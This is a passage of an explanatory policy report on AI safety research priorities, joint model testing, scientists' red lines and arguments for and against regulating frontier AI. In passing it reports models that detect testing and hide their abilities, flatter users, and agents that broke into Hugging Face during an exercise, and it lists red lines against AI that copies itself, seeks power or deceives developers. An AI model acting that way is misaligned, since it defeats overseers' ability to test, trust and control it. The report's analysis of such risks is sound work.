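In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from universities, AI developers and governments. They combined existing research plans, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, into *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which divides the research into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out what a system can do and how much harm it might cause. Development covers ways to build systems that do what people intend. Control covers ways to monitor a system in use and step in when it goes wrong. The areas are meant to back one another up, so that if tests miss a fault, monitoring might still catch it.

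A second meeting in May 2026 added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other systems for AI failures and attacks that prevention doesn't stop. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, explain that the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They report that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software more than tenfold. They also estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, which leaves defenders little time before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

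They want tests that work even when a model detects that it is being tested and hides what it can do. They also want ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Developers now use AI for much of their own safety testing, and people may struggle to understand how that supervision works.

The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Casper and colleagues argue that companies can agree on priorities and share much of what researchers learn while losing little or no competitive advantage. The argument is more convincing for priorities than for results. A list of topics reveals no secrets, and the consensus does not oblige any company to fund the work or publish what it finds.

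Casper and colleagues also say that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them, because developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed. In terms of the game, some existing methods evidently save less than the one point needed for companies to adopt them voluntarily.

### Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They accessed the models through the paid interface for software developers, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3, a model that reasons before it answers, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful tasks, such as planning an attack. All of the models except o3 sometimes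 flattered users or went along with their delusions.

When OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for factual accuracy, the models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more but also made more things up. Tests by outsiders are useful because a company tends to look for faults it already knows about, which its models may have learned to avoid.

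The exercise put little at risk. All of the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5, the successor to its tested models, by the time the results came out. Neither company could see the other's weights or training data, or delay the other's releases. Shortly before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Companies can apparently continue this kind of cooperation during a dispute, at least when they share so little.

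Government institutes have sometimes had earlier access. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The American testers reported that it solved 45 percent of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model they had tried. In July 2025 the American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is probably the best case for joint testing, because the flaws were specific and easy to fix, while a developer that learns its model may be misaligned has no such quick remedy.

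The two institutes also belong to a network with those of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which first met in November 2024. In the network's first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers all examined Llama 3.1 405B, using software from two members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The testers found that small differences in test setup could change a model's score. This matters because a treaty or law that relies on a capability threshold works only if countries get the same result when they test the same model.

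Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. Testers found that safeguards often worked somewhat less well in languages other than English, and that people still had to check the AI systems that graded the answers. China, the government whose cooperation matters most to Washington, does not belong to the network and has not taken part in these joint tests.

### Advising governments on limits

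Chinese and Western scientists have discussed limits on AI mainly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings whose leading figures include Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Diplomats call such meetings "track two" because the participants know their governments' concerns but do not speak for them. The scientists published statements from four meetings between 2023 and 2025.

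| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold; at least a third of developers' AI research spending to go to safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its developers |
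| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements on preparing for AI emergencies; evidence of safety from developers whose models pass certain thresholds; public money for research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Evidence from developers, before deployment, that people can control a model; red lines that countries can check; research on AI that is safe by design |

The scientists' requests became more practical over time. In Beijing they listed what AI must never do, and in Venice and Shanghai they focused more on how a developer could prove its model safe and how countries could check one another. Hinton signed the Beijing and Shanghai statements. Several of the Beijing red lines also appear in the Sanders-Casar bill's list of precursor characteristics, but this doesn't prove that the statement influenced the bill, because safety researchers had worried about these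 abilities for years.

The red line on self-improvement would be harder to apply now than it was to sign in 2024. Suppose a manager approves a research goal, AI agents do all of the work, and the manager approves the result. People have approved the improvement but may not understand it. Scientists could help by specifying how much human involvement the red line requires, which the Beijing statement left unspecified.

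Hinton, Bengio and 20 other researchers published a paper on this danger on 28 September 2026. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and Dawn Song, who leads AI research at Meta. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the argument. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research. Once AI can do their jobs, a company could run enough copies to match millions more researchers, and those copies could build better successors. Years of progress might then take months or less, which the researchers call an intelligence explosion. They cite Anthropic's figure that in August its AI did 26 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가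 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, they expect that within two years AI could do most of the complex projects that now take people months.

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and its research ability takes 12 months to double the first time. The AI is then twice as productive, so if the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work, it takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months. If the work keeps growing by the same factor, the third doubling takes less than seven months. Ten doublings take about 45 months, instead of the 120 they would take at 12 months each, and leave the AI roughly a thousand times as productive. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 2.5 / 2 = 15 months, and progress slows down.

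Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the researchers accept that a shortage of computer hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome some of these obstacles. Governments can accept the researchers' first recommendation, to find out how much AI research is already automated, without believing that an explosion is likely. Companies would have to report this, and governments would supervise them through auditors inside the companies, much like Amodei's embedded evaluators.

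The researchers' other recommendations go further. They want governments to consider a speed limit on capabilities and to make it possible to shut down dangerous experiments. They also want countries to develop verification tools before an agreement to slow down requires them. They ask governments to prepare emergency plans for cyberattacks, mass job losses and loss of control.

The employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft who signed did so in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit the companies. The signatures still matter politically because opponents of regulation often say that people who want limits do not understand how companies build AI, which is hard to say of a signer who is OpenAI's chief scientist.

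### Which research rivals can share

Rival governments have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so the Americans gained from making Soviet weapons safer. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a country could similarly share a method that stops AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided the method reveals no secrets.

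Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks of cooperating. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival more than oneself. It might expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid. And a partner might use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software to exploit later. They then judge four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Example | Main risks | Suitability for rivals |
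|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a developer used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a partner may build in a way to cheat | Good |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries may push for standards that favour their own companies | Good |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use it to improve its own AI or may tamper with it | More difficult |
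| Evaluations | Joint tests of how well models can hack | Testers may reveal national secrets or ways to get more out of a model | More difficult |

Verification is well suited to cooperation because it mostly confirms claims that the other side already knows about. So are protocols, since they are written records of existing knowledge. Joint tests are riskier because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found some years ago that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions, and developers have since built this into their products. A tester who finds a similar trick today would give a rival a way to improve its model along with the test result. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out joint tests, and point out that testing for bias or false statements gives away much less.

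This ranking fits what has happened. Allied institutes test models together, while Chinese and American scientists mainly write joint statements and research plans. But Bucknall and colleagues asked only what rivals could share safely, and deliberately did not assess how much good the sharing would do. Their four areas also do not include new ways of training models to be better aligned, which is close to what Hinton had in mind.

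That work is difficult to share because the best-known alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also made AI much more useful. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. When OpenAI applied this method to its GPT-3 models in 2022, raters preferred answers from a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original model with 175 billion. The method helped make ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT intensified the race.

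Companies quickly adopt safety methods that also make models more useful, because these improve their products, but for the same reason a government may not want a rival to have them. Scientists can more easily share methods that make models safer without making them more useful, but companies have less reason to adopt these methods, so there is a greater need for laws requiring companies to use them.

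Some research will continue whatever governments prefer. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

### Pugwash and Asilomar

Advocates of scientific cooperation often cite the Pugwash conferences. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. They and their successors kept meeting through the Cold War's worst crises. Their main achievement was to work out technical solutions that officials could use when politics allowed. In 1962, for example, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground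 nuclear tests, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted the idea in principle that December.

It was not enough for a full ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy wanted at least seven. In 1963 they banned all tests except those underground, which were the hardest to detect. Pugwash scientists probably also helped persuade Soviet officials that missile defences would make the arms race worse, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in 1972. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the scientists, but the Nobel committee thought them influential enough to give Pugwash and its co-founder Joseph Rotblat the peace prize in 1995.

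The International Dialogues are the closest AI equivalent to the Pugwash meetings, and their work on verification seems most likely to prove useful in the same way. But they have less time, since six years passed between the first Pugwash meeting and the first test ban, while the September paper predicts that much of AI research will be automated in two. Nuclear scientists also advised governments that owned the weapons and could stop the tests themselves, whereas the American and Chinese governments would have to restrain companies.

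In the 1970s, biologists agreed to limit their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept the most dangerous ones on hold. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health based its guidelines on these rules, and laboratories had to follow them to keep the agency's funding. The agency relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the risks turned out to be smaller than biologists had feared.

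Asilomar is the best evidence that scientists can pause promising research without a law. It worked partly because the people who asked for the pause were doing the experiments themselves. There were few of them, they published their work, and most depended on public money, which gave a government agency an easy way to enforce the rules. No biotechnology company had much to lose, because Genentech, the first to build its business on the technique, was founded a year later. The 2023 pause letter had far more signatures than Berg's, but no leading developer agreed to it.

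Asilomar also failed in a way that its participants could not have seen. Soviet biologists attended while their government was building a large secret weapons programme that would later use genetic engineering. Scientists may trust one another and still not know what their governments are doing.

### What outside scientists cannot see or enforce

Most frontier AI research is secret, and even METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted. The secrecy may increase. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI that is good at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, outside scientists will be testing the models that companies sell while companies use stronger ones to build the next generation.

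Open-weight models help to some extent, because any university can study how they work inside without asking permission, and Chinese and Western scientists can study the same model. If these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best models on sale, a method that works on them has a fair chance of working on the best ones too. It might still fail on a much more capable system, particularly one that can detect testing, and only the companies can check whether it does.

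Scientists also cannot make anyone follow their advice. AISI, for example, could only warn the British prime minister in November. Scientists inside the companies have more influence, because frontier AI depends on a few thousand people who would be hard to replace. If enough of them refused to work on a dangerous project, as Berg and his colleagues did, the company would struggle to continue it. But a refusal at one company would mostly help its rivals, so researchers would have to act together across companies and probably across countries. Their threat to refuse would also steadily weaken as AI became able to do their work.

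## The case against intervention and global coordination

Opponents of binding limits on frontier AI give several reasons, some of which undermine one another. Most frontier developers are American, so such limits depend largely on the US government, and President Trump's administration has resisted them because it fears losing to China. Other opponents think the rules would protect large companies from small ones, give too much power to whoever enforces them, or address a danger that will not arise.

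### Winning the race with China

The Trump administration believes that the country with the best AI will have an enormous advantage over the others, and that China will keep trying to become that country. American rules would bind only Americans. *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, saying that no developer could get 50 approvals from 50 states. But *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that he also said there must be "a central source of approval", so his objection to needing 50 approvals does not apply to a single regulator.

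Trump was less accommodating in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace. *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he wrote in posts on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) notes that this was the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for safety rules. In a phone call to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

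Trump's tone changed after the Democrats won the November elections. He told CBS that the risks were manageable, that he would work with Democrats and that "I don't mind guardrails". He still opposed any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position", and added that China had no guardrails, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that he did not make clear how much regulation he would accept.

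China does have guardrails. Its security assessments for public chatbots go further than any American federal law. Trump's claim is more accurate for training, which the Chinese measures mostly do not regulate.

Altman accepts that slowing down has drawbacks but thinks it is worth doing. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote in September, as quoted in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026). The United States has not won anything if its companies build a system they cannot control. Amodei wants to slow China down as well. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres remotely. He also wants stronger protection against theft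 of model weights and against distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. An administration that cared above all about its lead should welcome these measures, yet in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a slower pace would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent but raise the chance of China taking the lead from 10 to 30 percent. Slowing down would then be worthwhile if a Chinese lead were less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe, because it removes 5 percentage points of one risk and adds 20 of the other. People who take the catastrophe to mean human extinction will usually think it is worthwhile. Someone who considers the catastrophe a hoax will think that slowing down removes no risk, so any added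 chance of losing the lead is too much. Trump has conceded that there are risks to manage, so he needs an estimate of how much slowing down would change the chances of a catastrophe and of a Chinese lead, but he has not given one.

The objection is strongest against a long American pause that China does not join, and much weaker against audits and incident reports, which need not delay a model much.

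### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules of the agency that is supposed to supervise them to suit themselves. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier. Vance had a similar suspicion when AI companies asked for regulation, telling reporters that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

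David Sacks, now co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has made this charge most persistently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was calling federal testing of models a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side, quotes him as saying that such a queue would slow American companies "horribly" and that China would win.

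Sacks made his most specific complaint on 30 November, in reply to Amodei's second essay. OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?* quotes his post, which says that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to start at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Leading models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. Sacks concluded that the threshold would cover "as many smaller models and companies as possible", and that a start-up that fine-tuned an open-weight model above the threshold would presumably inherit "the full weight of the regime".

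Sacks is right that fixed costs hurt small companies more. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. In another post, which Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reprints from Axios, Sacks added that large laboratories usually have a single family of models to test, whereas other businesses use a "long tail of small custom models".

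Anthropic usually answers that the laws it supports exempt smaller developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework the company published in June 2026, which would cover a developer only if it passes the 10²⁵ FLOP compute threshold and also has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The start-up in Sacks's example would meet neither the revenue nor the spending condition. A company just above the revenue limit would pay about 4 percent of its revenue for the same $20 million bill, which is substantial but unlikely to drive it out of business. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the company's later draft bill translates these ideas into legislative language. Most of Sacks's complaint about start-ups would no longer apply if Congress keeps the revenue and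 spending conditions, but he is right if it keeps only the compute threshold.

Congress could also deal with fine-tuning directly. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one fifteen-thousandth of what Meta used to train it. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

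Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP could instead leave out capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, in two years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today with about 1.1 × 10²⁶. Anthropic proposes reviewing its criteria every year and eventually replacing compute with tests of capability.

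As an alternative, Sacks told Amodei and Altman on 13 September to slow down without asking for anyone's permission. In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he said that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and faced massive liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He also argued that customers would pay for reliability anyway after the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, compares this with the European Union, where stricter product liability rules start to apply on 9 December. Amodei has since said that companies should remain liable even when they comply with new safety rules. Liability and safety rules can therefore be combined, and liability alone would not cover the largest disasters.

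Sacks's advice also conflicts with the administration's main argument. The day after telling the two leading companies to slow down if they thought they should, he warned that China would "race ahead" if America paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. But if OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, China would gain about as much from a voluntary slowdown as from a compulsory one. Sacks could reply that companies would end a voluntary slowdown sooner, but others want a law for that very reason.

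Sacks is less opposed to regulation than his rhetoric suggests. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg that standards for transparency and audits were a good idea, provided the auditors had no ties to any AI company. Companies that ask for rules may profit from them, and a venture capitalist like Sacks may also profit from opposing them. It is more useful to ask which companies a rule covers, and whether it would still make sense if somebody else had proposed it, than to ask who profits.

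### Companies that design their own oversight

Dave Karpf, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies technology companies, objects to Amodei's plans but supports regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay, and Karpf thinks every proposal in it would benefit Anthropic. He thinks the government should write and enforce the rules, starting with the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers.

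Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An equally skilled evaluator working in the same office for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If the company's funders pay evaluators as much as its own staff, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but the law requires bank supervisors to be there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

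Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection, since he now wants a law to require evaluators and let regulators act on what they find. Congress could also have the government employ the evaluators and bill developers for them, much as American banks pay for their federal supervisors. The pay gap would remain, as would the problem of who chooses the evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi writes that under the bill, the government's only inside information about a developer would probably come from an evaluator the developer chose. Cimino says Anthropic is still thinking about how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the most lenient evaluator.

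Sacks and Karpf both doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, and both cite Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, on making companies liable. METR's record is better than they suggest, because it publicly said that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, but Anthropic still decided which of METR's evidence to redact. Sacks wants fewer new rules because he thinks companies will bend them, but Karpf wants the government to write stronger rules without the companies' help. Karpf's proposal is difficult because few people outside the companies know enough to write such rules.

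### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether frontier AI needs special treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They argue that turning AI methods into products is slower than developing the methods, and that people and organisations take longer still to learn to use those products. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Hospitals, banks and power companies also have safety rules and habits that stop them from quickly handing important decisions to a new system.

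On this view, a model's power to do harm depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do, so society should control it at that point. Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, while an email service can examine the link, the sender's address and thousands of similar messages. Making models refuse such requests would block honest users and do little to stop criminals. Better spam filters protect people whichever model the criminal uses.

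This approach, which they call resilience, includes better defences against hacking, systems that fail safely, and the skills and institutions to recover when something goes wrong. They also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more research on AI risks, since these help whether or not the pessimists are right. They oppose restricting who can develop powerful AI, because it would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies and exposed to a mistake by any one of them.

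They also doubt that a race must reduce safety. In self-driving cars, Uber gave up its programme in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after one dragged a pedestrian along a street. Waymo, which was more careful, kept going. But those accidents were public, and it was clear which company had caused each one. A company whose model helps a stranger design a pathogen may never be held responsible, and if a model escaped human control, it might be too late to hold its developer responsible.

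The Hugging Face break-in challenges the idea that harm arises in use. OpenAI was running the agents in a safety exercise and no customer had deployed them, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe protected nobody. They can fairly reply that ordinary security measures, such as tighter limits on what the agents could access, would have prevented the break-in. That is a good reason to require such measures inside AI companies, which goes beyond regulating products.

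AI research may also be the field in which new AI spreads fastest, since the developers are their own customers. Even there, human and physical bottlenecks matter. Suppose that AI does half of the work on a new model 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8

This is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, whose staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. If AI did its half of the work instantly, the whole would still go only twice as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such bottlenecks to last, while people who fear an intelligence explosion expect AI to take over more and more of the slow half. If AI did 90 percent of the work 12 times as fast, the whole would go almost six times as fast. The division of work inside the leading companies is therefore the best evidence on this question,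 and governments currently rely on the companies to reveal it.

Resilience is worth having on either view, and the scientists who met in Singapore in 2026 added it to their priorities. But it takes time to build. Hospitals and power companies cannot replace old software in a few months, so a country that relies on resilience also has a reason to want slower AI progress.

### Scientists who doubt that language models lead to superintelligence

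Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds what he calls world models. These learn to predict the consequences of actions, partly from video, whereas language models learn to predict text. He still believes that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they understand too little of the physical world and cannot really plan.

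For years he has illustrated this with a simple formula. A language model produces an answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. The mathematics is right, but it assumes that a model can never correct itself. Current models often notice a mistake and go back, and the length of cyber tasks they can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. This shows that errors need not accumulate as the formula predicts, though it does not prove that language models can become superintelligent.

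LeCun's scepticism was once the majority view. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general human-level AI. Most also opposed halting research until people could fully control such systems. Developers have since done much more than scale up those methods, so the survey is less relevant to the models of late 2026.

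Doubts about language models do not settle what governments should do. LeCun wants governments to regulate products and leave research alone, and he thinks engineers can build safety into a future system's goals. Gary Marcus also doubts that language models are enough, yet he signed the 2023 pause letter and asked senators for an agency that could recall models. An agent that breaks into computers needs regulating even if its successors never surpass people. If LeCun is right about language models, a ban on superintelligence alone would restrict their developers very little, though a pause on all training above 10²⁵ FLOP would still restrict them a great deal. If he is also right about world models, a future danger might come from a method that uses too little compute to reach today's thresholds.

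### Concentrated power and open-weight models

LeCun's larger fear is that a few companies will control AI. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would lead to this. The same week he signed a statement organised by Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, which argued that open models make AI safer because independent researchers can examine them. He also posted that people would increasingly get their information through AI, and that a few companies should not control the technology.

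In 2026, Sacks and others made the argument in commercial terms. When critics called Chinese open-weight models tainted by stolen American technology, Sacks replied that this label would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He pointed out that the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which they could run on their own computers without sending any data to China. A hostile opinion piece, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), argues that Anthropic depends on keeping its models closed and expensive, and that open models let small businesses innovate "without paying tribute" to Silicon Valley.

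Open models have these advantages, but users can remove their safeguards with a little further training. A few companies already control the frontier without help from regulators, because hardly anyone else can afford the chips. Most proposed laws do not mention open models, and a rule that covered only the largest developers would leave the rest free to publish.

Even a neutral rule could end open release at the frontier. A company that has published its weights cannot monitor how people use them or obey an order to withdraw the model. If regulators require monitoring and withdrawal for every model above some level of capability, no open-weight model above that level can comply. Lawmakers who want to keep such models would have to accept the risk of misuse or let open models trail the best closed ones until defenders had prepared. A halt like the one in the Scher draft treaty would stop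 new open models far below today's frontier.

Government power is also a real danger, but a lack of legislation does not remove it. A system whose only safeguard is a strong president should do little to reassure people who fear concentrated power. The Trump administration has already temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models, and the Pentagon tried to label the company's models a security risk. Trump boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Thezvi argues that a formal power to block models, which a company could quickly challenge in court, would be better than such improvised bans.

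Staying ahead of China also conflicts with keeping models open, because an American company that publishes its best weights gives away much of the American lead. People who support both goals can argue that the world will build on somebody's open models and that these should be American, but they then value influence over other countries more than having the most capable system.

### Deterrence instead of agreement

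Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, do not expect a treaty to stop the race, but they argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage could. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

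Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence. China would be at its mercy if the project succeeded and may perish with everyone else if the United States lost control, so China has a strong reason to stop the project. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. Each side could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack power supplies or data centres. A government that expects such attacks will not try for sole possession of superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation largely exists already, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on how far each step would escalate the conflict, building data centres away from cities and letting each other see more of what they are doing. They also want to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

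Whether the threat is believable depends mainly on the risk of war. Suppose that China values the present balance at 10, an American superintelligence at 2 and a war at −100. If sabotage is certain to work and has a probability w of starting a war, its expected value is:

10 × (1 − w) − 100 × w = 10 − 110w

This is better than accepting the 2 only if w is below about 7 percent. If sabotage works only half the time, so that China can expect 6 when there is no war, w has to be below about 4 percent. A hidden cyberattack might keep w that low, but a missile strike on a data centre in Texas almost certainly would not. The threat is therefore least believable when the milder steps have failed.

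Nuclear deterrence has two advantages over MAIM. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas nobody can say exactly which training run will lead to superintelligence. A country can also retaliate from its submarines after a nuclear attack, while sabotage has to happen before the other side succeeds. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that governments could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one by mistake. If a rival has a 60 percent chance of noticing a secret project in time and sabotage then works half the time, the project has a 70 percent chance of not being stopped. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the Scher draft, argues that governments need to agree on a red line well before superintelligence, because the last steps might happen too fast for anyone to respond.

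Deterrence therefore needs much of what a treaty needs, including shared definitions and a way to monitor the other side. The draft treaty also allows strikes as a last resort, but its inspections should make a war by mistake less likely. MAIM's advantage is that it does not need two hostile governments to sign anything, and it may be the option that remains if they refuse.

MAIM is also hard to reconcile with the other objections to intervention. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no single project will give a country decisive power, and bombing a data centre would start a war over an ordinary technology. The administration cannot safely win the race as it hopes if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, because China will have more reason to attack American companies as they get closer to a decisive lead.

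## What voluntary promises and laws have changed

By the time David Sacks told Amodei and Altman in September 2026 to slow down without asking permission, both of their companies had paused some training that summer, though no law required them to. Frontier developers have also made several written promises since 2023, and a few laws on frontier AI now apply to them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

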